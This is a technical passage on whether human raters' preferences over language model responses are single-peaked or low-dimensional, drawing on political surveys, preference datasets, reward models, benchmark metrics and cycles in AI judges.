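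Correcting for measurement error only moved the median country's result to −0.021, so noisy data alone doesn't explain it. The economic scale is the weakest of the four because in many countries it rests on a single question about redistribution. The study shows that one scale is too few in most places, but not that four is the right number, because Ibrahim and colleagues chose the four in advance. In 39 of the 81 countries with data on all four scales, people were most divided over democracy or over trust in elites, which a left–right scale would miss.

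Converse's second claim also held, but only in some countries. In eleven countries where social and economic positions went together, the median correlation was 0.12 among the third of people least interested in politics and 0.36 among the most interested third. Elsewhere, interest in politics made almost no difference.

Malka, Lelkes and Soto (2019) found similar evidence in an earlier study, *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?* In surveys from 99 nations, right-wing cultural views went with left-wing economic views more often than with right-wing ones. The researchers describe this as a contrast between wanting protection and wanting freedom, in both culture and the economy. The pattern was strongest in post-communist and less developed countries and among people who paid little attention to politics.

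Recent European research mostly supports two or more dimensions. Delespaul (2025) finds comparable economic and cultural dimensions among voters in eight democracies. Kurella and Rapp, in *Unfolding GAL TAN* (2026), find that Western European publics disagree along more dimensions than the party systems that represent them. Between 1990 and 2017, views on nationalism became more closely tied to the older political divisions, but views on the environment and gender roles did not. *SimPol* (2026) finds that opinions tend to vary along fewer independent dimensions in Western than in Eastern European countries.

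Even people who seem to share a dimension may understand it differently. Gidron and Tichelbaecker (2025), in *The European Ideological Space in Voters Own Words*, asked people in ten Western democracies what the economic and cultural divides meant to them. Different groups gave the divides different meanings, which is a problem for any guarantee based on a common axis. If one group thinks the economic divide is about taxes and another thinks it is about welfare for immigrants, they may place the same three policies in different orders along it, and then their rankings need not be single-peaked on any one line.

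### Americans, question by question

The United States had the highest correlation in the table, so its public should be the easiest to describe with one dimension. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 60,000 American voters to 46 policy questions. The first component explained 32 percent of the variation, the share the earlier calculation gives when every pair of questions has a correlation of about 0.3.

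The 32 percent is compatible with the correlation of 0.70 between American social and economic positions. A scale that combines many questions averages out what is peculiar to each, so two scales can be strongly correlated even when the individual questions are only weakly correlated. If two yes-or-no questions each split the public evenly and have a correlation of 0.3, a person's answer to one correctly predicts their answer to the other only 65 percent of the time. A rater's comparison of particular responses is more like an answer to one question than an overall score.

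Aldahoul and colleagues also measured how consistently each voter took one side, using an index that is 0 for someone who gives only liberal or only conservative answers and 1 for an even mix. The median voter scored about 0.79, or roughly 12 of 46 answers against the voter's usual side. Strong partisans averaged 0.61, or about nine answers. Even strong partisans are much less consistent than members of Congress, whose two parties barely overlap on the main dimension in the same researchers' scaling of votes since 2007.

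### Values arranged in a circle

In 1992 the psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed that people in all cultures recognise ten basic values, which are more general than opinions on policy. He arranged them in a circle, where neighbouring values, such as security and conformity, are compatible and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. For example, someone who cares a lot about tradition will usually care less about stimulation. Schwartz found support for this structure in many countries.

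A circle needs two dimensions and has no ends, so it has no middle position that guarantees a value won't be ranked last. The order around the circle is self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity and tradition (which share a position), benevolence, and universalism. Suppose three people's favourite values are hedonism, security and universalism respectively, and each person ranks the other values by how close they are to the favourite.

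| Favourite value | Ranking of stimulation, power and benevolence |
|---|---|
| Hedonism | Stimulation, power, benevolence |
| Security | Power, benevolence, stimulation |
| Universalism | Benevolence, stimulation, power |

Majorities prefer stimulation to power, power to benevolence, and benevolence to stimulation. Schwartz's theory describes how values go together across many people and doesn't require each person to rank them strictly by distance. But it doesn't support the idea that basic values lie on a line.

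### Which population raters resemble

Legislators' disagreements come closest to having one dimension, followed at some distance by those of strong partisans and of politically interested people in a small group of mostly wealthy democracies. Unlike legislators, raters have no party leaders and no public record to defend, and developers don't normally choose them for their interest in politics. A general pool of raters should therefore disagree more like the public than like Congress.

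American raters' opinions might still be fairly close to one-dimensional on political prompts. Adding raters from other countries could change this, even if opinion within each of those countries is also close to one-dimensional. If we combined equal numbers of Americans and Austrians with the same averages and spread of opinion, the correlation between social and economic positions would be only about 0.12, because the two groups' correlations would nearly cancel.

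Developers often give raters written guidelines, which might align their judgments the way party discipline aligns votes. If so, a low number of dimensions would reflect the guidelines and might disappear if the developer changed them. Most prompts also have little to do with politics, so a rater's views on taxes and abortion may be unrelated to how much detail that rater wants in an answer about painkillers.

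## How many dimensions disagreement about model responses has

People judge a response by its writing as well as by the opinion in it. Someone who opposes gun control may prefer a fair summary of both sides to a clumsy argument for their own side, and we can't learn from a survey of political opinion how they would rank the two. Several research teams have collected people's judgments of the responses themselves. On average these judgments follow a simple pattern, but the main datasets rarely contain one rater's full ranking of a set of candidate responses.

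### An argument for each side and a balanced answer

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, built a dataset called PARETO around 20 contested issues in the United States, including abortion, gun control and school vouchers. They collected ten questions on each issue, nearly all from Reddit users, some neutral and some strongly worded. Language models wrote eight responses to each question, 1,600 in all. Five of the eight were the default answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama. GPT also wrote an argument for each side and a balanced response that gave each side one short paragraph.

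The 7,434 American participants stated their positions on four of the issues, read one response on each, and said how much they approved of it. The table gives average approval on a scale from 0 to 1. The first column of figures covers people on the more conservative side of each issue, and the second covers those on the more liberal side.

| Response | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
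| Conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Balanced response | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude's default answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini's default answer | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT's default answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok's default answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama's default answer | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 |

If we put the balanced response between the two arguments, average conservative approval falls from 0.74 to 0.68 to 0.47 from one end to the other, and average liberal approval falls from 0.75 to 0.69 to 0.48 in the opposite direction. Neither group rates the balanced response lowest, so both sets of averages are single-peaked on this axis.

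This is a weak test, because two rankings of three responses always fit some axis. These averages could have failed to fit this particular axis only if one side had liked the balanced response least. The design also made this result more likely, since GPT made the balanced response by shortening and combining the two arguments.

The default answers don't fit this pattern, because both sides prefer the balanced response to Grok's answer, by 0.08. Each side ranks the other side's argument last, so the two arguments would have to be at opposite ends of any shared axis. Each side also ranks its own argument first, so the two sides would have to rank everything in between in opposite orders. Their agreement about the balanced response and Grok's answer therefore rules out a shared axis, as agreement did for the cautious and permissive raters in the lock example. Each average is based on about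 1,860 ratings, so a gap of 0.08 is unlikely to be chance, although gaps of 0.01 could be.

The likely explanation is that people on both sides value some quality that Grok's answers lacked, like the "valence" that political scientists add to their spatial models. This failure of single-peakedness is harmless in itself, since two rankings can never produce a majority cycle, but the individual rankings behind the averages might produce one.

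### What the averages leave out

Each participant read only one response per issue, so PARETO doesn't show how anyone would rank the eight responses, or even two of them. As with the average ratings of refusals, these averages could hide many people who like the middle response least. Suppose 28 percent of people on the conservative side dislike hedging and would score the conservative argument 0.75, the balanced response 0.5 and the liberal argument 0.75. Another 40 percent would score them 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25, and the remaining 32 percent would score them 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5. The averages would then be 0.75, 0.68 and 0.47, almost exactly the real ones, even though 28 percent of these people like the balanced response least.

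The participants' comments give only a rough idea of how common such people are. Participants rarely disliked the balanced responses strongly, giving them very low marks in 4 percent of evaluations, compared with 14 percent for the one-sided arguments. Some of those who did dislike them objected to hearing the other side at all, and one wrote that on school vouchers "There are not two sides of this coin". That person could still fit the axis by ranking the opposing argument even lower. Only a rater who preferred the opponents' plain argument to the balanced response would not fit the axis, and no participant had the chance to compare the two.

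Positions on the issues also varied along more than one axis. When Stray and colleagues applied principal components analysis to participants' positions, the first component separated liberals from conservatives, but the second explained almost as much of the variation. Opinions on labour unions and the death penalty were more closely aligned with the second. The exact size of the second component is doubtful because each person gave only four answers, but a simple count also suggests more than one axis, since most participants took a mix of liberal and conservative positions.

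Raters' preferences can still be single-peaked on each prompt. Black's theorem requires only one axis for each set of candidate responses, and the axis can differ between prompts. But a developer who placed each rater at a fixed point on a left–right line would often mispredict which side that rater takes.

### First choices among four responses

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people about responses to everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel plans. The participants came from nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 prompts and chose a favourite from four responses to each. Two responses expressed opposed values, one was balanced, and one was a Llama model's default answer. For most prompts, the opposed values were the two ends of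 one of Inglehart and Welzel's two dimensions from the World Values Survey.

The researchers scored each choice 0, 0.5 or 1 on the relevant dimension, excluded choices of the default answer, and averaged each person's scores. In every country the averages clustered around the balanced position, but a substantial share of people fell into each of the four combinations of values.

A pool that is symmetric around a centre would help majority voting, but averaging produces a central cluster by itself. If the two dimensions came up equally often, each person faced about seven prompts on each. Someone who picked at random among the three scored responses would then average 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.15. The cluster therefore doesn't show that most people have balanced tastes, and part of the spread around it may be noise.

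We also can't test whether preferences are single-peaked from first choices alone. Whatever order we put the responses in, each one is the favourite in some single-peaked ranking, so any set of first choices fits every possible order. For example, if 100 raters each pick a favourite among a traditional response (T), a balanced one (B) and a secular one (S), their choices are consistent with single-peaked preferences whichever response we put in the middle.

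| Favourite | Raters | First possibility | Second possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 30 | T, B, S | T, B, S |
| Balanced | 40 | B, S, T | B, S, T |
| Secular | 30 | S, B, T | S, T, B |
| Majority relation | | B, S, T | Cycle |

In the first case, all the rankings are single-peaked, and the balanced response beats each of the others 70 to 30. In the second, the raters who favour the secular response rank the balanced one last. The traditional response then beats the balanced one 60 to 40, the balanced one beats the secular one 70 to 30, and the secular one beats the traditional one 70 to 30. A survey that asked raters only for their favourite response would give the same result in both cases.

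When a rater picks a favourite from four responses, we learn which response they prefer in three of the six pairs, but not in the other three. This limit also applies to Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues released along with the survey, because its raters also picked one response out of four. The dataset has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which is unusual because large preference datasets often have only one rater per prompt.

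### Candidate sets that hide disagreement

The survey used deliberately varied responses. To see how much variety models provide by default, Zhang and colleagues gave the same prompts to 21 language models and used GPT-4o to score the answers on the same two dimensions. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell on the side of secular and self-expression values. Only 41 percent of people's scores lay in the region the models' scores covered.

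Developers usually build a candidate set by sampling responses independently from one or more models. When the researchers drew four responses this way from a single model, at least one expressed traditional values only 15 percent of the time, on average across models. For survival values, the figure was 30 percent.

Suppose a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss". Some raters would like a reply that draws on their faith and others would prefer a secular one. If all four candidates are secular, these two groups can disagree only about matters such as warmth and length. In a model where raters score responses by weighing their attributes, a rater with weights w prefers response x to response y when

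w·(x − y) > 0.

An attribute that is the same in responses x and y cancels out when a rater compares them. If no candidate set varies in religious content, a rater's weight on religious content never affects a choice, and no statistical method can recover that weight from the choices. Researchers therefore can't find more dimensions in raters' preferences than the candidates differ on.

Disagreement can look simpler than it is when the candidate responses are similar. Raters' preferences might fit a single axis of length when all the responses are secular, but no longer fit any single axis once the set includes a religious reply. Similarity doesn't reliably prevent majority cycles, though, because they can still appear by chance in small samples when responses are hard to tell apart.

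To test how much the candidate responses matter for training, the researchers took prompts from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people from 75 countries and various language models. GPT-4o chose the response that better expressed a given value, so only the candidates differed between experiments. Fine-tuning on choices among independently sampled responses barely moved a model towards the chosen value, even when the responses came from 21 models. The researchers then asked a single model to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values". After fine-tuning on choices among these, the fine-tuned model expressed the value better than the original in roughly 70 to 90 percent of comparisons, up from about half.

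Community Alignment uses a varied set of candidate responses, which gives raters more to disagree about. But whoever designs the set also influences which dimensions of disagreement appear. Responses written to represent the ends of two dimensions will reveal how raters differ on those two, but may reveal little about a third.

### Reward models with hidden factors

Another approach is to infer the dimensions from raters' choices. A latent-factor reward model represents the differences between raters with a few unnamed quantities, much as factor analysis does with survey answers.

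*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) gives each rater an ideal point in a space, and the rater is more likely to choose the response whose point is nearer to it. To place a response in the space, a pretrained language model turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, and a small trainable network turns that list into a point. The reward model also learns K prototypes, which are ideal points that all raters share. Each rater's ideal point is a weighted average of these prototypes, with no negative weights.

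Suppose two prototypes are at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and a rater gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The rater's ideal point is then (1, 0). A response at (1, 1) has a squared distance of 1 from that point, and a response at (3, 0) has a squared distance of 4. If we use the difference of 3 as the score difference in the Bradley–Terry formula, the rater has a 95 percent chance of choosing the first response.

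Training adjusts the network, the prototypes and all the raters' weights together until the predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. For a new rater, the network and prototypes stay fixed, and training fits only K weights to that person's choices.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) replaces the prototypes with a small set of shared reward functions. Each function scores every response, and a rater's personal reward is a weighted average of those scores. Suppose response A scores 3 on the first function and 1 on the second, while response B scores 1 and 2. A rater who gives the first function weight t and the second 1 − t scores A at 1 + 2t and B at 2 − t, and so prefers A if t is above one third. Nobody specifies what the functions should measure, and they need not match any quality that has a name.

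In LoRe, raters disagree along one fewer dimension than there are factors. With one factor, every rater has the same reward function. With two, raters differ only in t, so their preferences are single-crossing, as with two attributes, and majorities cannot cycle if raters follow their scores without error. With three factors, majorities can cycle, as in the example of helpfulness, harmlessness and clarity.

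These limits depend on how the model restricts the weights. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) allows negative weights, so one rater can dislike what another likes. One factor is then enough to represent two camps with opposite rankings, and two factors are enough for a cycle.

Freedman uses the fitted reward models as a jury, which ranks several candidate responses and votes on them. A jury with two factors and no negative weights could never produce a cycle, even if the people it represented had cyclic majorities. The absence of cycles in such a jury's rankings would therefore not be evidence about people, because the model itself rules cycles out.

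### How many factors improve predictions

Extra factors have so far added little on real data. Chen and colleagues applied PAL to people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts and measured how often it predicted choices held out from training.

| Prototypes | Correct for raters in the training data | Correct for new raters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.28% | 59.20% |
| 5 | 59.66% | 59.45% |
| 10 | 59.51% | 59.15% |

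On the summary data, one ideal point for everybody did as well as ten. PAL can detect distinct groups. With simulated raters who belonged to between two and six groups, its accuracy approached 100 percent once it had enough prototypes and data. Chen and colleagues think the summary result comes from how the data were collected. The collecting team gave raters a strict rubric and kept only those who agreed with the team's own judgments often enough, and such guidelines can evidently remove disagreement before anyone tries to measure it.

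In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found a bug in the code that accompanied LoRe's early results. The code stored the chosen response as ordinary text and the rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a reward model could identify the rejected response by its punctuation. Correcting the bug lowered accuracy on new comparisons from about 98 percent to about 59 percent.

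Eldagla and colleagues then fitted their own model, which divides each rater's weights into a part shared by the whole pool and a personal part, and allows negative weights. They tried between 1 and 20 factors on 200 English-language raters from Community Alignment. The model correctly predicted about 67 percent of new comparisons, and the number of factors made almost no difference. Removing the personal parts changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The personal parts gave no reliable benefit on PRISM either.

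Taken at face value, this result means the data support no dimensions of disagreement, because the only useful direction is one all the raters share. But that direction mispredicts about a third of the comparisons. Some of those errors must come from careless or near-random choices. Others may come from real disagreements that don't carry over from one prompt to another, which a fixed set of weights for each rater would not capture.

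### Twenty-one reasons and fifteen named dimensions

Researchers who ask why people prefer one response to another find more dimensions. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) used 18,319 choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models. GPT-4o suggested reasons for each choice, which produced 4,469 different labels. The researchers grouped these labels and kept the 21 groups that each applied to at least 1 percent of the choices. Those groups covered more than 89 percent of the labels. The most common were clarity (48 percent of choices), thoroughness (39 percent) and accuracy (29 percent).

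As a check, 50 people tried to explain some of the choices using a list of possible reasons. They picked "other reason(s)" 8.35 percent of the time, so Vodrahalli and colleagues conclude that the categories cover over 90 percent of people's preferences.

The figure of 21 depends partly on the 1 percent cut-off, but the bigger problem is that it counts reasons for choices rather than dimensions of disagreement. If every rater gives accuracy the same weight, accuracy may explain many choices but no disagreement. Raters could use all 21 reasons and still rank responses identically. If they instead differed independently in how much weight they gave each reason, their disagreements would have about 20 dimensions. The study doesn't distinguish these cases because it didn't compare how different people weigh the same reasons.

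The 15 dimensions for model responses in *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) raise a similar difficulty. In this method, a language model lists reasons for choosing each of two options and condenses them into named dimensions with a low and a high end. The researchers set the number of dimensions in advance, at 15 for language model responses and wines and 10 for films and moral dilemmas. The 15 dimensions for responses capture about 6 percent of the variation between the texts' embeddings, which is 14 percent of what the best possible 15 directions would capture.

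Texts differ in many ways that don't affect anyone's choice, so the low figure doesn't mean that the dimensions miss 94 percent of what people care about. It also doesn't show that 15 dimensions are enough. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested their method on human choices only for films and moral dilemmas. In those tests, restricting the preference model to the named dimensions improved its predictions, which is good evidence that a small number of dimensions can help when data are scarce.

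### A few choices per rater

There is usually very little data about each rater. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) assembled a benchmark from people who had made at least five comparisons. After filtering, the median number of comparisons per person was 7 for Chatbot Arena and 22 for PRISM. Seven choices can't determine 15 freely varying weights, because many very different sets of weights would predict all seven correctly.

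A flexible model can therefore fit people's past choices without learning much about their preferences. In the tests by Eldagla and colleagues, LoRe matched 99.5 percent of the choices in its Community Alignment training data but 61 percent of new ones. On the benchmark, PAL and two other personalised reward models correctly predicted between 54 and 61 percent of choices, where guessing would get 50 percent. Ryan and colleagues had deliberately made the task hard by keeping comparisons on which model judges disagreed. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization* (2026) also criticises existing factor models for treating each person's estimated weights as exact, however few choices they are based on.

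For these reasons, a large number of factors may show only that the researchers chose a flexible model, and a small number may reflect too little data from each rater. The median PRISM user in the benchmark wrote 14 different queries, so a consideration that matters for one query in twenty would come up less than once on average for that person, which is too little for a model to learn how much they care about it. In the simulations by Chen and colleagues, extra prototypes even reduced accuracy when each rater had made few comparisons. A researcher with such data would be right to use one factor for prediction even if the raters differed along three dimensions.

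However, scarce data can't fully explain why personal weights didn't help. When Eldagla and colleagues looked only at the 141 raters with 200 or more comparisons, the weights still didn't help. They also planted an artificial disagreement in the PRISM data by dividing the raters into two camps with opposite preferences along one direction. With a moderately strong signal, personal weights predicted 88 percent of new choices, compared with 57 percent for a single shared direction. If the real raters had formed two camps that disagreed this strongly and consistently, the method would probably have found them.

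It could still have missed weaker divisions, or ones that the underlying reward model's representation of text doesn't capture. It would also have missed much of any disagreement that varies by subject. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that humour and originality mattered more in questions about the arts than in questions about computing, where people cared mainly about accuracy and clarity. Someone who wants religious comfort after a bereavement may have ordinary tastes in travel advice. If many disagreements are like this, raters have no fixed ideal points for a factor model to find. Their rankings of the responses to a given prompt might still be single-peaked or value-restricted, but researchers need each rater to rank the whole candidate set to find out.

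## Tests of the restrictions on real rankings

Full rankings are slow to collect, so most preference data consist of choices between two responses. But developers can't tell from the totals of such choices whether raters' preferences are value-restricted, no matter how many they collect. Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements*, compare two populations that rank the same three alternatives, A, B and C. In the first, all six rankings are equally common. In the second, half the people rank A first and half rank it last, and each half is evenly split over B and C. Every pairwise vote in both populations is a tie. Yet the first population includes all the rankings required for a cycle, while the second is value-restricted because nobody in it ranks A in the middle.

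The two populations do differ in the share of people who pick A as the best of the three, which is a third in the first and half in the second. Ouaguenouni and colleagues therefore propose recording how often each alternative comes first in every subset. With three responses, these frequencies are enough to work out the share of raters who hold each ranking. For example, anyone who prefers A to B but doesn't pick A as the best of the three must have the ranking C, A, B, so the share with that ranking is the share who prefer A to B minus the share who pick A from all three. It is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 in the first population and 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 in the second.

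A developer could put each of these questions to a different random sample of raters, without asking anyone for a full ranking. With 1,000 raters per question, however, the estimated share for a ranking has a standard error of about two percentage points, so a ranking that nobody holds would be hard to distinguish from one that 2 percent hold. A more direct test is to have several raters each rank the same three or more responses.

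### Looking for an axis

Once a developer has full rankings, finding an axis is quick. Elkind and colleagues describe a method that builds the axis from the ends inwards, using the fact that a response some rater ranks last must be at one end. For ten responses, this avoids trying all of the roughly 1.8 million possible arrangements, counting mirror images once.

In the lock example, raters 1 and 2 rank the full instructions (E) last and the other three rank the flat refusal (A) last, so A and E are the ends of the axis. Among the remaining three responses, raters 1 and 2 rank D last and the others rank B last. D can't go next to A because it would then lie between A and B, both of which rater 1 prefers to D, and rater 1's ranking would have a valley. So D goes next to E, B goes next to A, and C goes in the middle. If three different responses had come last at any stage, there would have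 been no axis.

The test for group-separability starts from any one rater's ranking. It looks for a place to cut the ranking in two so that every other rater ranks everything in one part above everything in the other. It then repeats the search within each part.

Elkind and colleagues report two patterns that cannot occur in single-crossing preferences, where raters can be lined up so that opinion on each pair of responses switches at most once. In the first pattern, four raters between them give all four possible combinations of answers on two pairs. Two switches divide the line into at most three stretches, so at most three combinations can occur. In the second pattern, three raters judge three pairs, and a different rater is in the minority on each. Whichever rater stands in the middle disagrees with both of the others on one pair, so opinion on that pair switches twice.

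One careless rater can make a profile fail any of these tests. If 100 raters share an axis but each has a 1 percent chance of submitting a ranking that doesn't fit it, the whole profile will be single-peaked on that axis only 37 percent of the time. With 1,000 raters, it almost never will be. A more informative measure is the number of raters a developer would have to remove for the rest to fit.

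Finding the smallest number of raters to remove so that the rest have single-peaked preferences is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large case. A fast method does exist for single-crossing preferences. The difficulty hardly matters for typical candidate sets, since five responses have only 60 possible axes and a computer can count the raters who fit each one. The count needs a baseline, because with only three responses, some axis will always fit at least two thirds of the raters.

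### Language models ranked by metrics

Gordienko and colleagues ran tests of this kind on AI benchmarks, with metrics as the voters instead of people and AI models as the candidates instead of responses. Each metric ranks the models by score. Most of the data come from HELM MMLU, which records how language models perform on test questions in 57 subjects.

The researchers used 83 sets of three to nine models, with four accuracy metrics and two efficiency metrics, running time and output length. The table shows their results for every combination of three metrics, as shares of all the profiles on individual subjects.

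| Metrics | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Transitive majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three accuracy | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100.00% |
| Two accuracy, one efficiency | 82.39% | 88.33% | 99.94% |
| One accuracy, two efficiency | 39.79% | 53.61% | 80.84% |

The first row mostly reflects agreement among the accuracy metrics, which rank the models almost identically because they differ only in how much extra text or odd formatting they allow around a correct answer. In the second row, two metrics that nearly agree can outvote the third, which explains why majorities were almost always transitive even when the profile wasn't single-peaked.

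The third row is the most interesting, because there the metrics really conflict. Random rankings of the same sets of models would be single-peaked 46 percent of the time, so these profiles were single-peaked less often than chance. A likely reason is that accurate models tend to be slower, so different metrics put different models last. Majority voting still produced a ranking in four fifths of these profiles. In the others it produced a cycle, as with three models on questions about formal logic:

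| Metric | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4, Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5 |
| Running time | Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 |
| Length of output | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Qwen1.5 |

These are the three rotations from the bakery example.

The share of single-peaked profiles also fell sharply as the number of models grew. With three metrics of any kind, 93 percent of profiles were single-peaked for sets of three models, 59 percent for sets of five and 23 percent for the set of nine. For random rankings, the shares are 78, 11 and 0.004 percent, so a single-peaked profile of nine models is much better evidence of real structure than one of three.

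Gordienko and colleagues also tested two benchmarks of simpler machine-learning methods: PMLB, which compares six methods on accuracy and two kinds of robustness, and OpenML, which compares seven on accuracy, training time and prediction time. The conditions in the next table are single-peakedness, group-separability, and a near-consensus in which no two metrics disagree about more than one pair. The HELM figures are for one accuracy metric, running time and length.

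| Benchmark | Profiles | At least one condition holds | Transitive majority | One candidate beats all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU | 4,731 | 3,081 (65%) | 3,825 (81%) | 3,965 (84%) |
| PMLB | 63 | 17 (27%) | 51 (81%) | 60 (95%) |
| OpenML | 80 | 4 (5%) | 40 (50%) | 61 (76%) |

None of the 80 OpenML profiles was single-peaked and only four were group-separable, yet 40 had a transitive majority. The other 40 had a cycle, but in 21 of them one method still beat all the others.

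A developer testing human raters should also expect majorities to be transitive more often than the conditions are met, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The percentages found for metrics don't carry over to raters, though. Three metrics can supply at most three different rankings, while 1,000 raters could supply hundreds, and a single ranking can break the exact restriction. On the other hand, most raters care at least somewhat about accuracy and clarity, while a metric such as running time doesn't measure whether an answer is right. Raters' rankings might therefore agree with one another more than rankings by accuracy and speed do.

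### Elections and surveys

Rankings by people almost never satisfy the restrictions exactly. According to Elkind and colleagues, none of the profiles of complete rankings without ties in PrefLib, a public library of preference data, is single-peaked. They also describe a study in which two sets of Irish election data came close to fitting a two-dimensional version of single-peakedness, once the researchers let each voter misplace a few candidates. But the two-dimensional version doesn't prevent majority cycles.

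Cycles nevertheless seem to be rare in real elections. Elkind and colleagues cite five studies, published between 1970 and 1998, as evidence. The American surveys that violated Sen's condition but had transitive majorities fit this pattern. If a developer's raters failed every test of a restriction, that would be normal and wouldn't mean that their majority preferences were cyclic.

The rarity of cycles isn't strong evidence of structure either. If everyone in a large electorate ranked three candidates at random, a cycle would occur only about 9 percent of the time. The chance rises with the number of candidates, so contests among three main parties are a weak guide to how often cycles occur when raters compare eight or ten responses.

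### Rankings before and after a discussion

*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2012) found that people's preferences were closer to single-peakedness after discussion than before. The data came from Deliberative Polls, in which the organisers survey a random sample of the public, give the participants balanced briefing material, have them discuss the issue in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. List, Luskin and colleagues describe their study as the first empirical test of the idea that deliberation protects against cycles by bringing preferences closer to single-peakedness.

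The change was larger on issues that had been less prominent and among participants who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. List and colleagues also found that the change wasn't merely a by-product of people agreeing more on the answer. People can agree on what a question is about and still disagree on what to do. In the lock example, raters might agree after talking that the issue is how much to reveal to a possible burglar. That would give them an axis from refusal to full instructions, even if each preferred a different point on it.

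The result for less prominent issues is encouraging for AI developers, since few people have settled views on how a model should answer most prompts. But raters usually work alone, and written guidelines are at best a partial substitute for discussion.

A varied pool of raters may also find it hard to agree on what a question is about. For example, the rater who disliked hedging didn't fit the axis from refusal to compliance. If a discussion removed that dislike, the votes would fit the axis better, but the group would lose a legitimate point of view.

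### Cycles built from attribute scores

Gordienko and colleagues searched HELM MMLU for cycles and found at least one in 51 of the 57 subjects. With 22 models and six metrics, each subject offered up to 30,800 combinations of three models and three metrics, so a search this large would probably find some cycles even if they were rare. The result shows that cycles exist in these data, but the earlier percentages are a better guide to how common they are.

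Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, built a dataset entirely of cycles to test whether a more flexible model than Bradley–Terry could learn cyclic preferences. They started from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated scores for responses' instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They then selected responses that formed a cycle when the criterion changed from one comparison to the next.

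Suppose three responses have these scores.

| Response | Honesty | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 4 |

A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness, and C beats A on honesty. Each comparison reflects a real difference in scores, but together they form a cycle because the criterion was chosen separately for each pair. Neither criterion produces a cycle on its own, nor would a vote between the two, since two rankings never can.

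Such triples are easy to find. A triple qualifies if the response ranked lowest on one criterion beats the response ranked highest on that criterion when the two are compared on the other criterion. If the two criteria were unrelated and had no ties, half of all triples would qualify.

The four resulting datasets contain between 216 and 363 examples each. The researchers selected every example because it formed a cycle, so the datasets can't be used to estimate how often cycles occur. No pool of human raters voted on the examples. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also give some UltraFeedback examples that they say form cycles without a change of criterion, but a few chosen examples can't establish how common such cycles are.

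The datasets show how much accuracy a single score loses when preferences are cyclic. Bradley–Terry reward models predicted between 50 and 63 percent of the comparisons correctly, while the more flexible model predicted all of them. A single score can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so 63 percent is close to the best that any single-score reward model could do.

### Judges who contradict themselves

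All the restrictions assume that each rater has a ranking, but a rater who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has none. The clearest figures on such cycles come from AI models acting as judges, which developers often use in place of people. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) collected 1.3 million human choices between long answers to questions and asked three language models to judge a sample of the pairs. The models' own choices formed cycles at rates of 4.7 percent for GPT-4o, 12.2 percent for Llama-4 and 15.3 percent for Gemini-2.5.

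These rates describe the AI judges, not the human annotators. Jahan and colleagues don't say in their discussion of transitivity how many triples the rates are based on, so it is hard to tell how precise the rates are. For comparison, a judge who tossed a coin for every pair would produce a cycle in 25 percent of triples.

Simple slips could account for rates like these. Suppose a judge has a true ranking of three responses but makes a mistake on each pair with probability e, independently of the others. A cycle appears if the judge gets only the comparison of best and worst wrong, or gets only that comparison right. The probability is

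e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e).

If the reported rates are shares of all triples, they correspond to error rates of about 5, 14 and 19 percent.

The same formula shows that cycles reveal only a minority of a judge's mistakes. With an error rate of 10 percent, 27 percent of triples contain at least one mistake, but only 9 percent form a cycle. In the other 18 percent of triples, the judge's answers form a consistent but wrong ranking. A test for single-peakedness would count some of these wrong rankings as real exceptions to the axis.

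Random mistakes rarely change which response wins in a large pool of raters. If a share p of raters prefer A to B and everyone makes a mistake on that pair with probability e, the expected share of votes for A is e + (1 − 2e)p. With e at 15 percent, a majority of 60 percent shrinks to 57 percent. The expected majority stays on the same side for any error rate below one half, even if the rate varies between pairs, as long as supporters of both responses have the same rate on a given pair. But because the margin is smaller, a developer needs more raters to be sure which response is ahead.

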